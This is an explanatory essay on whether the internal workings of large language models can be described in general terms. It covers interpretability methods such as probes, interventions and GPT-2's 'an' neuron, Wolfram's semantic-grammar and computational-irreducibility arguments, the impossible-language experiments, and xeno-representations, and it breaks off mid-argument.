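# The Semantic Structure Inside Large Language Models and Whether It Can Be Described in General Terms

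## How a language model works, and what it would mean to describe it

A large language model is a computer program that takes a text and calculates how likely each word or piece of a word in its vocabulary is to come next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude use these models to write by picking a likely next piece, adding it to the text, and repeating the calculation on the longer text. The result is mostly grammatical and mostly makes sense, although no programmer gave the model rules of grammar or definitions of words. The model's behaviour depends on billions of numbers, called weights, produced by an automatic process of adjustment. These weights must contain something about how language works. Whether people can describe it in terms shorter and more general than the weights themselves is an open question, on which researchers and theorists disagree.

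### One sentence on its way through a model

In *We Found An Neuron in GPT-2*, Miller and Neo (2023) traced how GPT-2 Large, a model OpenAI released in 2019, processes a short text. In the first sentence, somebody climbs a pear tree and picks a pear. The second sentence is unfinished: "I climbed up the apple tree and picked". GPT-2 Large gives "an" a probability of 64% as the next word. This is puzzling because English uses "an" before a vowel sound, so the right article depends on the word after it, and the model produces only one word at a time. It has to choose between "a" and "an" before it produces "apple".

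The program first splits the text into tokens, the units on which a model operates. Some tokens are whole words and others are fragments, as *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) notes. The model has a list of numbers, called an embedding, for each token in its vocabulary. It adds a second list, which encodes the token's position in the text, to this embedding. Each list has 1,280 entries in GPT-2 Large, so we can picture it as a point in a space of 1,280 dimensions, where words with similar meanings tend to lie close together.

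From here on every token has its own running list of numbers, the residual stream. GPT-2 is a transformer, as are most of today's language models, and a transformer is a stack of layers that each read the residual stream and add something to it. GPT-2 Large has 36 layers, numbered from 0. Because the layers only ever add, the state of the stream at any depth is a plain sum:

stream after layer *n* = embedding + everything that layers 0 to *n* have added

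*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on how models work internally, lists this additive form among the main reasons transformers are well suited to analysis. A researcher can separate the total into the contributions of each component. An activation is the list of numbers the model computes at one layer for one token.

Each layer has two parts. The attention part carries information from one token to another. For each token, it computes three short lists of numbers, called the query, the key and the value. It then compares the current token's query with its own key and the key of each earlier token, multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the products. The higher the sum for a token, the more of that token's value is added to the current token's stream. *A Full Description of an LLM*, an online supplement to a book by Eliezer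 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, gives a small example with the query (−1, 1, −2) and the keys (1, 2, −1) and (−2, 1, 1). The sums are 3 and 1. Raising 2 to each of these powers gives 8 and 2, so the layer mixes 80% of the first value with 20% of the second. (Real models use the number *e*, about 2.718, instead of 2, and run many such comparisons in parallel.) In the apple text, attention has to bring information about "apple" to the position of "picked", because the model computes its prediction from the last token's stream. Miller and Neo found that this transfer happens mainly in layer 26.

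The other part of a layer, the feed-forward part, consists of neurons and processes each token separately. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the entries in the stream and passes it through a simple function that turns negative results into about zero. The result is how strongly the neuron fires. The neuron multiplies its own fixed list of numbers by this strength and adds the product to the stream. Neuron 892 in layer 31, for example, fires on the apple text, and the list it adds points in much the same direction as the embedding of "an".

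After the last layer, the model scores each of the roughly 50,000 tokens in its vocabulary by comparing the token's embedding with the final stream of the last token. A standard formula turns these scores into probabilities that add up to 1. Neuron 892 has added something close to "an" to the stream, so the score of "an" goes up. Miller and Neo observed this by applying the final step early, to the stream between layers. Through the first thirty layers the scores gradually shifted towards "a", the more common article, and at layer 31 they shifted sharply to "an".

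Choosing the article seems to take grammar (an article fits after "picked"), some knowledge of what grows on an apple tree, and the fact that "apple" starts with a vowel sound. But the opening sentence about the pear helps a good deal. Without it, Miller and Neo found, the model was more likely to continue with other words, such as "up". The fruit in that sentence also shares its name with the tree, so a model could predict "apple" from the pattern without any information about orchards. Copying the opening sentence word for word would not explain "an", however, because it would produce "a".

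### Training, grammar and meaning

Neuron 892 formed during training, without anyone designing it. Training starts from random weights. The training program feeds the model text written by people, checks what probability the model gave to the actual next token, and works out which tiny change to each weight would have raised that probability. It makes all these changes at once and moves on to more text. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, whose weights it has published, on 15.6 trillion tokens, which took roughly 38 septillion operations (38 followed by 24 zeros). Engineers choose the number of layers, the length of the lists and the kind of arithmetic. As Stephen Wolfram, a physicist and the founder of the software company Wolfram Research, writes in *What Is ChatGPT Doing … and Why Does It Work?* (2023), "nothing except the overall architecture is 'explicitly engineered'". Chatbot makers then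 train the model further on people's ratings of its answers, which changes its manner a good deal but builds on what it learned from predicting text.

A language model must give sensible probabilities for text that has never occurred before, so its weights must capture regularities that carry over from old text to new. A large table of which words follow which would not be enough, because there are too many possible sequences. Wolfram calculates that 40,000 common English words can form 1.6 billion pairs and about 60 trillion triples. Possible 20-word passages outnumber the particles in the universe, so almost any passage of that length is new.

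Those regularities include syntax, which concerns where each kind of word can go, and semantics, which concerns what words and sentences mean. Wolfram illustrates the difference with the sentence "Inquisitive electrons eat blue theories for fish." It is grammatical because the adjectives precede their nouns and the verb has a subject and an object. But electrons do not eat and theories have no colour, so the sentence describes no situation. A false sentence such as "Electrons are heavier than protons" does describe a situation, though not the real one. Linguists have long been able to write down much of syntax as explicit rules, but no comparable body of rules separates meaningful sentences from meaningless ones. Language models nonetheless produce meaningful sentences almost all the time.

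### How researchers look inside

Researchers can inspect every number in a running model, a level of access neuroscientists don't have to the brain. Working out what the numbers represent is harder, and researchers mostly try to do it in one of two ways.

A probe is a small classifier trained to predict some property of the input from a model's activations. To test whether the activations encode that a noun is plural, a researcher collects them for thousands of nouns, labels each noun singular or plural, and trains the probe on half of the examples. If the probe then labels the other half correctly, the activations contain the information, but the model may not use it. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, calls this disconnect between the probe and the model a main limitation of the method and notes that early work largely took the connection for granted.

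The gap is easiest to see in a network small enough to inspect completely. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) describes a hand-built network that adds three numbers using three inner units. Unit A holds the sum of the first two numbers, unit B holds the sum of all three, and unit C holds the third number. The network multiplies A by 0, B by 1 and C by 0, then adds the results to produce its output. If the inputs are 1, 2 and 3, the units hold 3, 6 and 3, and the output is 6.

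Suppose a researcher who does not know the weights guesses that the network works as a person might, by adding the first two numbers and then the third. A probe on unit A finds the sum of the first two numbers without error, and a probe on unit C does the same for the third number. Both results fit the guess, but the guess is wrong because the output does not depend on either unit.

An intervention exposes the mistake. The researcher changes an activation while the network is running and checks whether the output changes as the guess predicts. Geiger and colleagues run the network on 4, 5 and 6 and record the value in unit A, which is 4 + 5 = 9. They then run it on 1, 2 and 3, but replace the value in unit A with 9. If the network added the third number to the value in A, the answer would now be 9 + 3 = 12, but it is still 6.

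A hand-built network proves only that this can happen. Ravichander and colleagues (2020) found in *Probing the Probing Paradigm* that it also happens in training. They trained networks of an older type on artificial tasks. A network with 600 units did the main task about as well as one with few units, but a probe could read more from the larger network. Networks with spare capacity had learned properties of language that the task did not require. Belinkov reviews intervention studies on language models, some of which found that the model used what the probe had found, while others found that it did not always do so. Barez and colleagues therefore recommend using probes to suggest hypotheses and interventions to test them. They also warn that a probe's failure does not show that the information is missing, since the model may hold it in a form that the probe cannot read.

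Miller and Neo tried this swap on a real model, GPT-2 Large. When they replaced "apple" with "lemon", the model scored "a" above "an". They then ran the lemon text again and set neuron 892 in layer 31 to its strength on the apple text, changing nothing else. This restored 50% of the original gap in score between "an" and "a". Resetting all the neurons in layer 31 in the same way restored 49%, so the layer's other neurons contributed nothing useful here.

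This is good evidence that the model uses neuron 892, but weaker evidence about the whole mechanism, since half of the effect comes from elsewhere. Interventions can also miss parts of a mechanism, because the researcher has to choose the layer, token and component in advance. Large models often hold the same information in several places, so changing one copy may make little difference even if the information matters.

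### Three things that people call a description

When someone says that a language model can or cannot be described, it is worth asking which kind of description they have in mind.

One kind of description is the full list of weights and operations. Anyone can download this list for Llama 3.1 405B. It contains 405 billion weights, including 16,384 numbers for each of 128,256 tokens and some 570 million attention weights in each of 126 layers. The list is complete, so anyone who carries out the operations gets exactly the model's probabilities, although a text of 1,000 tokens takes about 810 trillion steps. But it is close to useless as an explanation. Soares read out the first 32 of the numbers that stand for the word "right", which took two minutes and four seconds. He reckoned that reading all of them would take more than seventeen hours and leave him knowing no more than before about what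 "right" means in the model. *A Full Description of an LLM* states that nobody on Earth knows what these numbers mean. That would be too strong a claim about model weights in general, since Miller and Neo worked out the effect of the numbers that neuron 892 adds to the stream, though they needed experiments as well as the list to do so.

Another kind is the explanation of a single behaviour. Researchers often present it as a circuit, a set of connected components that together carry out one step or task. The apple text shows part of one. Attention in layer 26 brings in "apple", neuron 892 responds, and the score of "an" rises. Such an explanation can hold beyond the text that led to it. When Miller and Neo ran some 10 million tokens of varied text through the model, they found that the more strongly neuron 892 fired, the more often "an" was the top prediction. *Interpreting Context Look-ups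 in Transformers* (2024) calls such units next-token neurons. Still, Miller and Neo write that they lack a full answer even to their own question, because other neurons also promote "an", and what they did learn is about one word. The neuron they tried next, for "though", also promoted "however". Researchers could collect thousands of such findings without arriving at a general principle.

A general account of a language model would name the kinds of structure in which the model holds information and the rules by which these combine. It would be far shorter than the list of weights and would apply to texts and behaviours that nobody has yet examined. Wolfram gives an example from physics that illustrates the difference. One can drop a cannonball from every floor of a tower and record the times in a table, or find a formula that gives the time for any height, including heights nobody has tested.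 Researchers have parts of a possible formula for language models. These include proposals about what the units are, such as the idea that models pack more features into an activation than it has dimensions (superposition), and tools such as sparse autoencoders for separating those features. Barez and colleagues say that nobody has rigorously proved the field's core hypotheses.

Gan, Ren and colleagues (2026) judge in *Beyond the Black Box*, a survey of theory, that understanding lags so far behind engineering that people have to treat the models largely as black boxes. They attribute this to the models' size and to abilities and failures that appear only in large models and are hard to explain within a single framework. Size is the lesser problem for a general account, because a rule does not get longer as it covers more cases. But if a model's many behaviors share no rules, a short description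 of them may not exist.

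## Wolfram's claim that models discover rules of meaning

Stephen Wolfram thinks shared rules exist and belong to language itself. Less than three months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Wolfram (2023) argued that the network behind it had found regularities in how meanings combine. He called these regularities a semantic grammar. Nobody had written them down, but he thought people now could.

### From a finite network to laws of language

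Wolfram's argument starts from size. GPT-3, the model on which OpenAI based ChatGPT, has 175 billion weights. A human brain has about 100 billion neurons and perhaps 100 trillion connections between them. ChatGPT produces language respectably with a finite network of very simple units. Before it appeared, Wolfram writes, one might have imagined that this required something more than a network of neurons, perhaps even some undiscovered physics.

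This could happen in two ways. One is that simple rules generate great complexity. Wolfram's usual example is rule 30, which sets the colours of a row of black and white cells. Each cell's next colour depends only on its present colour and those of its two neighbours. The pattern soon looks random, and the only general way to find the thousandth row is to work out the 999 before it. He calls this computational irreducibility. But he doubts that it explains much of ChatGPT, because engineers build networks in a way that limits it. Training relies on small changes to the weights, which irreducible computation would make very hard to work out.

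Wolfram therefore prefers the other explanation, that language is "at a fundamental level somehow simpler than it seems". If so, training must have led the network to the regularities that make language simple, and these are now implicit in its weights. He strongly suspects, but has not proved, that people who could state these regularities could do what ChatGPT does, but more directly and transparently. A linguist who commented beneath the essay saw no reason for surprise, arguing that languages cannot be hugely complex because children learn them very fast, and that linguists had worked with fairly simple models of them since 1970.

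### What a semantic grammar would contain

A syntactic grammar sorts words into nouns, verbs and so on. For meaning, Wolfram wants finer categories, which might include the concept of moving and the concept of an object, meaning something that stays the same thing wherever it is. A rule of semantic grammar would then be that objects can move. "The elephant traveled to the Moon" obeys this rule, since an elephant is an object and traveling is a way of moving. The sentence doesn't have to be true, because the grammar covers what makes sense, including in fiction. The sentence about electrons that eat theories would presumably break a similar rule about eating. In a July 2025 interview, Masters of Automation's *Stephen Wolfram*, he said people knew that most English sentences go noun, verb, noun, but had no rules for which kind of noun goes with which kind of verb.

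Rules like these depend on a model of the world, because someone has to decide what kinds of things there are and what each kind can do. Wolfram's company has worked on part of such a model for four decades. Its programming language, the Wolfram Language, has precise symbols for cities, molecules and much else. It could represent "two pounds of apples" and calculate their nutritional value, but in 2023 it had no symbol for "I bought". Wolfram proposed a symbolic discourse language to fill such gaps. It would need notation for everyday actions and small systems of inference, for example that an object which moves from A to B and then from B to C has moved from A to C. The grammar alone could produce text that makes sense locally, but keeping a longer text consistent would also require the inferences.

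Wolfram cites Aristotle's logic as a precedent. The argument "All fishes are blue. This is not blue, so it's not a fish" remains reasonable whatever terms replace "fishes" and "blue." Wolfram imagines, half in jest, that Aristotle found such patterns by going through many examples of rhetoric, much as a training program does with text from the web. Two thousand years later, these patterns became the basis of digital circuits through formal logic, and Wolfram expects semantic grammar to develop in the same way.

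The comparison with syllogisms makes Wolfram's proposal look better than it should. A syllogism is short because it ignores what its words mean, but a rule about what can eat what depends on those meanings. Ordinary usage also often breaks such rules. Everybody understands "Inflation ate my savings", although inflation can't literally eat and savings aren't food. A second sense of "eat" or a rule for metaphors could cover this case, but whether the grammar is short depends on how many such additions it needs.

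### Two attempts to see the rules in a network

If a text is a point in a space of many dimensions, then continuing the text traces a path. Wolfram asked whether "semantic laws of motion" constrain these paths, as the laws of physics constrain the path of a planet. He found some order beyond the closeness of words with similar meanings. Sentences containing "crane" separated into those about birds and those about machines. For some analogies, the direction from one word to its partner was similar across pairs. At any one point on a path, the most probable next words formed a fan that spread in a more or less definite direction, but after 40 steps the three-dimensional plot looked "like a mess".

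Wolfram suggested that he might be using the wrong variables, and that in better ones the path could be as simple as a geodesic, the shortest route across a curved surface. A three-dimensional plot discards nearly everything in a space of 768 dimensions (the smallest GPT-2) or 12,288 (GPT-3), so such a law is possible and the plot is weak evidence against it. But a law that might exist in unknown coordinates isn't evidence for semantic grammar either.

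The other attempt was an experiment on syntax, using a language with only two symbols, the opening and the closing bracket. A sequence is correct if every bracket has its partner, so "(()())" is allowed and "())(" is not. Wolfram trained small transformers on correct sequences. A network with one attention block (one layer) learned very little. A network with two blocks and about 400,000 weights converged after about 10 million examples. It correctly gave a low probability to stopping while a bracket was still open, but after a balanced sequence it gave a 15% probability to another closing bracket, which is always wrong. It completed short runs of opening brackets correctly but failed on longer ones.

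Longer sequences might be harder for the network because they could require it to distinguish smaller numbers from zero. Suppose attention counts each opening bracket as 1 and each closing bracket as −1 and takes the average. A balanced sequence gives 0. If two brackets are still open, the average is 2 divided by the length, which is 0.2 for ten brackets and 0.002 for a thousand. Wolfram does not report what his network computed, and it may have used another method. Since one block could in principle calculate this average, his failure with a single block may be due to training rather than a limit of the design.

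Wolfram thought such networks were "too computationally shallow" for exact counting because a single pass through the layers has no loops. He considered English easier because nearby words usually give enough hints. He added that ChatGPT itself had trouble matching brackets in long sequences and would probably fail at more sophisticated formal logic for similar reasons. He was describing the models of early 2023. Current models write long programs, in which one unclosed bracket is an error, and formal proofs that a computer checks line by line. They can also work through a count in writing or run a program to do it. Wolfram had himself noticed that writing could get around the limit, because every token a model produces goes back in as input, which adds a loop around the single pass.

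The bracket experiment gives Wolfram's larger claim mixed support. The rule for brackets can be stated in one sentence, yet a network with 400,000 weights did not fully learn it. A short rule can therefore lie behind a great many weights, as Wolfram's claim requires. But the network also got most short sequences right without having learned the rule, and ChatGPT's fluency could likewise rest on millions of local hints with no compact law behind them.

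### Regularities without short rules

The weakest step in Wolfram's argument is from regularities to rules that people can state. English speakers say "strong tea" and "heavy rain", and hardly ever "heavy tea" or "strong rain". The preference is consistent and learners pick it up from examples, but no one could derive it from a short rule. A network that learns enough such preferences will write good English. Its success would show that language is regular, but not that the regularities can be reduced to rules people can state.

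Wolfram's own figures fit this picture fairly well. ChatGPT has a couple of hundred billion weights, and OpenAI trained it on a few hundred billion words. He calculates that the network needs slightly less than one weight to carry the information in each word of training text, and concedes that this is "rather little 'compression'". If a few laws lay behind language, we might expect more compression. He answers that the network's encoding is very likely far from the shortest possible, and the bracket experiment supports him.

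In any case, the ratio is a poor measure of how long the rules are, because engineers choose it and their choices have since changed. Llama 3.1 405B was trained on 15.6 trillion tokens, or about 39 for each weight. Models also use many of their weights to store facts. On a livestream in October 2025, Wolfram called it absurd to train a model until it contains the third digit of the population of Paris, which a database could supply. Until somebody can separate the weights that carry such facts from those that carry rules of meaning, nobody can tell from the total number of weights how many rules there are.

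Others have drawn different conclusions from the same success. IAI's *LLMs show language does not describe reality* treats it as a discovery that natural language is "self-predicting", meaning that the words already written are enough to generate the next one even if the words are arbitrary marks to the model. On this reading there would still be regularities to find, but they would be in sequences of words and need not involve objects, movement or any other category of meaning.

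### Earlier attempts to write meaning down

Wolfram writes that little has happened since Aristotle in working out the categories that a symbolic discourse language needs, which is unfair to the many people who tried. In 1668 the English clergyman John Wilkins published a "philosophical language" based on forty classes of things. Each letter of a word narrowed down the thing's place in the scheme, so that *de* meant an element, *deb* meant fire, and *deba* meant a flame. But an apple is a fruit, a food and an item for sale, and a single hierarchy can give it only one place. Wilkins's classes also provide no general test of which combinations make sense.

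The philosophers Jerrold Katz and Jerry Fodor proposed such a test in 1963. They attached markers such as "human" or "physical object" to the senses of words and specified which markers each word accepts in its neighbours. Their proposal is very similar to the semantic grammar in Wolfram's essay, which came sixty years later. It ran into the difficulty with metaphors, and it had no obvious point at which to stop adding markers, because almost any fact about a thing can affect which words suit it.

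Richard Montague, a logician, took the opposite course around 1970. For a fragment of English, he wrote mathematically exact rules that derive the meaning of a sentence from the meanings of its parts, including hard words such as "every" and "a". The rules gave a powerful account of how meanings combine, but mostly left words like "buy" and "eat" as unanalysed symbols. Such rules can accept the sentence about the electrons and treat it as merely false.

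Two later schemes did supply Wolfram's missing symbol for "I bought". In the 1970s, the computer scientist Roger Schank reduced verbs to about a dozen basic acts. Buying apples became two transfers of possession, with money going to the seller and apples to the buyer. With the psychologist Robert Abelson, he added scripts for familiar situations, such as a visit to a restaurant, so that a program could infer that a customer who ordered a meal probably ate it. People had to write a script for each situation. In the linguist Charles Fillmore's frame semantics, "buy", "sell", "pay" and "cost" all evoke one commercial scene with a buyer, a seller, goods and money, and each verb emphasizes different parts of it. FrameNet, a project that began in Berkeley in 1997 to record such frames, has described more than a thousand. The catalogue is useful, but it has to grow to cover more vocabulary.

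The biggest effort was Cyc, which the computer scientist Doug Lenat began in 1984 to encode common sense as logical statements from which a program could draw conclusions. He had the resources to hire scores of people and expected the work to take a few thousand person-years. In *Logic, Math and AI*, Wolfram calls Cyc "a magnificent experiment", although he never managed to use it, and concludes that logic alone is not enough to represent the world. A better formalism might have helped, but Lenat's staff also had to find and enter each piece of common sense. The Wolfram Language has grown through decades of similar labour.

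The blog New Savanna (2026) attributes the problem to the categories themselves. Researchers never settled on the right set of concept types and link types for semantic networks, which are diagrams of concepts joined by labelled links. In 1981 the linguist David Hays tried to avoid this problem by tying concepts to a system of continuous quantities modelled on perception. A concept's identity then depended on measured values, so nobody had to fix the full list of types in advance. Language models are more like Hays's system than like Cyc, because they too work with continuous quantities and have no fixed list of concepts. Their success where hand-made systems failed is good evidence that the regularities were there to learn. But they needed billions of numbers to succeed, which gives no reason to think the earlier lists were nearly complete.

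### Would the same models learn an impossible language?

The linguist Noam Chomsky has an objection that would undercut Wolfram's claim. If a network could learn any language at all, including ones no human could acquire, its success with English would reveal nothing special about human language. In a March 2023 newspaper essay, Chomsky and two colleagues asserted that models like ChatGPT "are incapable of distinguishing the possible from the impossible". An impossible language might place a word by counting, for example always four words after the verb. Rules in human languages refer to phrases nested inside other phrases and, in Chomsky's view, never to a word's numerical position in the sentence.

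Kallini and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Mission: Impossible Language Models*. They took BabyLM, a collection of English text comparable in size to what a child encounters, and altered it to create impossible languages, some with shuffled words and others with grammatical markers whose position depended on counting. They trained copies of GPT-2 small on each version and compared their perplexity on new text, a measure of how uncertain a model's predictions are. The models did worse on the impossible languages. In a second experiment, models trained on the ordinary agreement rule distinguished grammatical from ungrammatical constructions more sharply than those trained on the counting rules.

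*Studies with impossible languages falsify LMs as models of human language* (2025) disputes what this shows. The hardest of the artificial languages shuffled every sentence at random, leaving little order for any learner to find. The models easily learned some of the languages that were shuffled by a fixed scheme, although no child would. The objection seems right about the random shuffles, because even a learner with no bias towards human language would do badly on noise.

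Later experiments that went beyond English gave a less clear result. *Anything Goes?* (2025) reports that GPT-2 small usually had lower perplexity on real languages than on their impossible variants, but the difference was sometimes not significant, especially late in training. Perplexity separated the real languages from the impossible ones with a score of 0.75, well short of completely. The study calls this a soft preference. *Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally* (2025) found that difficulty for a model varied more from one language to another than between a language and its impossible variants.

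The most recent of these experiments, *Large Language Models and Impossible Language Acquisition* (2026), found a wide gap. GPT-2 small finished with a loss (the average penalty for poor predictions) of 0.83 on natural language, 1.63 when negation followed an odd-or-even rule, and 1.81 when the text was reversed. Reversing a text removes no information, so an ideal predictor of whole texts would do equally well in both directions, and any gap must come from the learner or the set-up. But the researchers trained only one model per condition, so the result needs repeating before anyone builds on it.

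Steven Piantadosi, a psychologist at Berkeley, answered Chomsky more broadly in *Modern Language Models Refute Chomsky's Approach to Language* (2023). He argued that models learn syntax from text with no grammar built in, which removes a main reason for supposing that children must be born with one. He had already questioned the idea of an impossible language in 2014, when he and Edward Gibson calculated that showing statistically that no human language can have some property would generally require more independent languages than exist. A pattern may be missing from the world's languages by accident, or because it makes communication awkward. *Language models as tools for investigating the distinction between possible and impossible natural languages* (2025) points out that direct tests on people are difficult, because adults already know a language and raising a child on an impossible one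 would be unethical. The commentary therefore proposes calibrating models on clear cases before using them on doubtful ones.

Chomsky's assertion seems too strong, since the models do not treat all languages alike. But their preference is too weak and uneven to give Wolfram's claim much support. The experiments also altered word order and grammatical markers, so they did not test semantic grammar. Such a test would need languages with ordinary syntax but unfamiliar rules of meaning, for example ones where theories eat and objects never move, and would compare how readily models learn them.

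### Where Wolfram has taken the idea since

Wolfram has stood by the claim and repeated it in the 2025 interview. New Savanna (2024) quotes him as still describing semantic grammar as something ChatGPT had revealed about language, and as wanting to launch "a serious project" on a symbolic discourse language. The blog's own candidate for a semantic grammar is the "great chain of being", an old ordering of the kinds of things that exist. But Wolfram's *What If We Had Bigger Brains?* (2025) describes networks as containing millions of "emergent concepts", clusters of activations for which human languages mostly have no words. A grammar over millions of mostly unnamed categories would differ greatly from a rule that objects can move. Wolfram also writes that it is "not clear" how grammatical structure might emerge in a network.

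By October 2025, Wolfram was more pessimistic about explaining what happens inside the models. On the livestream, he said he had fairly good evidence that much of it consists of "lumps of irreducible computation" for which no good human narrative exists, much as he had argued about machine learning in general in 2024. This is consistent with the 2023 essay, in which he already expected people to build semantic grammar in a language of their own design rather than read it off the weights. But it means that a complete semantic grammar, if he ever writes one, could describe what makes sentences meaningful without explaining how the model produces them. He also mentioned an unpublished project, several years old, to give language models a "symbolic backbone", and said he did not know whether it would work. None of the essays he published between February and August 2026 announces a symbolic discourse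 language in its title.

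## The view that no general explanation is possible

Wolfram's later pessimism came from experiments on systems far simpler than GPT-2. In *What's Really Going On in Machine Learning?* (2024), he simplified neural networks until he could draw every step of their working, but he seldom found a mechanism. He concluded that training does not usually build anything a person could explain, and that machine learning will never have a general science of the traditional, mathematical kind.

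### Training by random mutation

He started with an ordinary network of about 100 weights and trained it by the usual method to compute a simple function with a few jumps. The values inside it already looked very complicated. He then limited each neuron to input from at most two others, and next replaced the continuous numbers with discrete values. He found that the simplified systems could still learn.

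The simplest of these systems is a grid of black and white cells that Wolfram calls a rule array. The top row is the input, and each row determines the next, as in rule 30. But each position in the grid uses one of two rules, and the choice of rules acts like the weights in a network. His first example uses rules 4 and 146. Under rule 4, a cell will be black in the next row only if it is black now and both its neighbours are white. Under rule 146, it will be black if it is white now and exactly one neighbour is black, or if all three cells are black. A lone black cell therefore stays where it is under rule 4, while under rule 146 it turns white and the cells on either side turn black.

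The training program switches the rule at one random position, runs the array again, and undoes the switch if the result is further from the goal. One goal was a pattern that starts from a single black cell and dies out after exactly 50 steps. A person could achieve this by using rule 4 everywhere except for a single rule 146 in the black cell's column, at the right row. The black cell would stay in place until that row and then vanish, and its neighbours, which follow rule 4, would stay white. Random mutation normally misses this solution but easily finds others, most of which produce an intricate tangle of cells that happens to end on time.

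The results were similar on tasks closer to what networks do. After 50,000 mutations, an array came close to computing the function with the jumps. Other arrays, built from the logical operations AND and XOR, learned to compute simple logical functions, including rule 30 itself. (AND gives black if both inputs are black, XOR if exactly one is.) Rule 30 has a short formula:

new cell = left XOR centre XOR right XOR (centre AND right)

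Wolfram translated this formula into an array piece by piece, and anyone who has the formula can see how that array works. Mutation tends to produce considerably smaller arrays that give the same outputs but have no visible structure, and nothing in the training favours the readable version.

Wolfram compares training a neural network to building a wall. A mason can make bricks to a plan or fit together whatever stones are lying about. If the mason used found stones, the wall's pattern can be explained only by which stones were there. "There's no overarching theory to it in itself," he writes. Computationally irreducible behaviour is common even among very simple programs, so a search through them mostly picks up irreducible pieces. He thinks irreducibility also explains why such a crude search succeeds, because it makes the effect of each change close to random, so there is nearly always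 a way out of a dead end. He expects that engineers would lose most of what machine learning can do if they insisted on networks that people could understand.

Wolfram allows that every irreducible system contains "pockets of reducibility", regularities that let an observer predict something without running every step. The pressure of a gas, for example, obeys a simple law even though nobody can follow all the molecules. A general account of language models would have to describe such a pocket. Wolfram points out that large networks already show some regularity in their overall behavior, such as smooth error curves during training. He doubts that this regularity reveals how they process information, and likens it to an EEG, which records the brain's electrical activity as a whole.

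### From rule arrays to language models

Wolfram judges mostly by eye and did not prove that the arrays are irreducible. They may look tangled only because he plotted the wrong quantities. Researchers have fully explained a small network that does modular addition (the arithmetic of clock faces), even though its method is hard to see in its raw weights.

One objection is that Wolfram evolved his arrays by random mutation, while language models are trained by working out in which direction to change every weight. That is closer to a method he calls steepest descent, where the program tries every possible switch and makes the best one. When he used this method on a uniform array, with a fixed lifetime as the goal, it led to a solution he describes as very "mechanical". On the function with the jumps, it got stuck. The search method can therefore affect whether a readable mechanism appears,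 but the objection is weaker than it looks, because the ordinary network he started with was trained in the standard way and was also hard to read.

The goals in Wolfram's experiments seem a bigger problem. The 50-step task has one starting row and one number to hit, so a solution that works by accident does as well as one that works by a mechanism. In the function task, Wolfram could train the array on every input it was meant to handle. A language model constantly receives text that has never occurred before, and a solution that just happens to work on old text is unlikely to work on new text. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) describes the opposite view from Wolfram's, which it calls the Principle of Explanatory Optimism. This principle holds that humans can understand the generalising algorithms that networks learn. It is also a conjecture,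 but it does not cover networks that only fit a fixed set of cases.

Wolfram's later experiments, in *What's Special about Life?* (2025), support the point about goals. He evolved four-coloured cellular automata, in which a single rule applies everywhere, for many purposes. One was to produce a row of three equal blocks, red, blue and yellow, after 50 steps. Over some 4,000 mutations, the patterns first became complicated and then lost nearly all their complexity as they approached the goal. Another was to end with equal numbers of all four colours. Some solutions again happened to work, and changing one cell typically upset them. When he kept only mutations that also held up after small disturbances, the exact solutions were often simple. The goal of a 50-step lifetime, a leading example in the 2024 essay, was too loose to remove the complexity. He reports that the search method made little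 difference. He now expects systems that have evolved for a simple purpose to show patches of recognisable mechanism, with some irreducible behaviour between them.

It is hard to say how much of this applies to language models. They have to handle new text, which resembles the demand for robustness. But they never predict perfectly, and when Wolfram relaxed the demand for exactness even a little, the complexity returned. He also limits the result to computationally simple purposes, and predicting human writing may not be one. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), a review of research on mechanisms inside networks, warns that findings from toy models may not apply to large ones, and this warning covers both Wolfram's arrays and the modular-addition network.

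If the 2025 picture is roughly right, we should expect to find many local mechanisms in a model, with a lot of clutter around them. Neuron 892 fits this fairly well, since it restored half of the gap between "an" and "a" and something else accounts for the other half. Even a mechanism that people can follow may not be the only one that fits the evidence. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) raises this problem for the whole field, and suggests either adopting stricter criteria for what counts as an explanation or stating what purpose an explanation is meant to serve.

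### Whether Wolfram contradicts himself

In 2023, Wolfram treated irreducibility as an obstacle to learning, because learning relies on regularities and irreducibility limits them. Eighteen months later he held that learning succeeds because of irreducibility, though he still thought that large chunks of it were hard to fit into a system that grows by small changes. He had also changed his mind about what happens inside a network, where he had first expected little irreducible computation and now expected it even on easy tasks.

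His view of language did not change. In the closing notes of the 2024 essay, he repeats his suspicion that the success of language models points to regularities in human language that nobody had clearly identified. The two positions are compatible, and the evolved arrays for rule 30 are a small example. Their outputs follow a one-line formula, but a person cannot tell which formula by looking at the arrays.

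In May 2025, Wolfram suggested how a network could have concepts even if its underlying activity is irreducible. Many different inputs can lead the network to settle into the same state, much as many photographs can lead to the word "rock". The detailed activity would be very hard to describe, but on a larger scale the state is robust and can serve as a unit. A semantic grammar could then be a pocket of reducibility whose rules apply to these units.

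This preserves the grammar, but the grammar would not help people predict when a model was about to break it. For example, the rule for matching brackets does not explain the errors made by the network that Wolfram trained on brackets.

### Concepts that humans lack

People might be unable to explain even a model with orderly workings if it relied on internal distinctions that they cannot grasp. *Xeno-Interpretability* (Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, 2026) calls these distinctions xeno-representations. The paper defines them as M minus H, where M is all the distinctions that a model represents and uses, and H is those that people can adequately relate to a human concept.

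Pierucci and colleagues imagine a feature that becomes active for a deceptive promise, for a chord sequence that avoids its expected ending, and for an exception that changes how a legal rule applies. "An expectation that fails" roughly covers these cases, but the model might be using a more exact relation that no human concept captures. Such a concept would be more alien than one that a language merely has no word for. Russian requires speakers to choose between *goluboy* for lighter blue and *siniy* for darker blue, and English speakers easily see the difference even though English has one word for both. It would also be more alien than an odd combination such as a mermaid, which people understand because they know both parts.

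If models contain such things, it is surprising that researchers keep finding familiar ones, such as sentiment, location and refusal. Pierucci and colleagues compare this to the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why we have seen no aliens in such a vast universe. They attribute it largely to how researchers search. A probe needs labelled examples, so it can find only properties that somebody has thought to label. Researchers also tend to judge the results of less directed methods by whether a person can give them a sensible label. This is a good reason not to treat the published findings as a fair sample of what models contain, but it isn't evidence about what the rest looks like.

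### The argument from counting

Pierucci and colleagues also offer a mathematical argument that possible distinctions outnumber descriptions. They define a property of a model's internal state as the set of possible states that have it. A description is a finite string of symbols, in English, mathematics or computer code. All finite strings can be put in a single endless numbered list.

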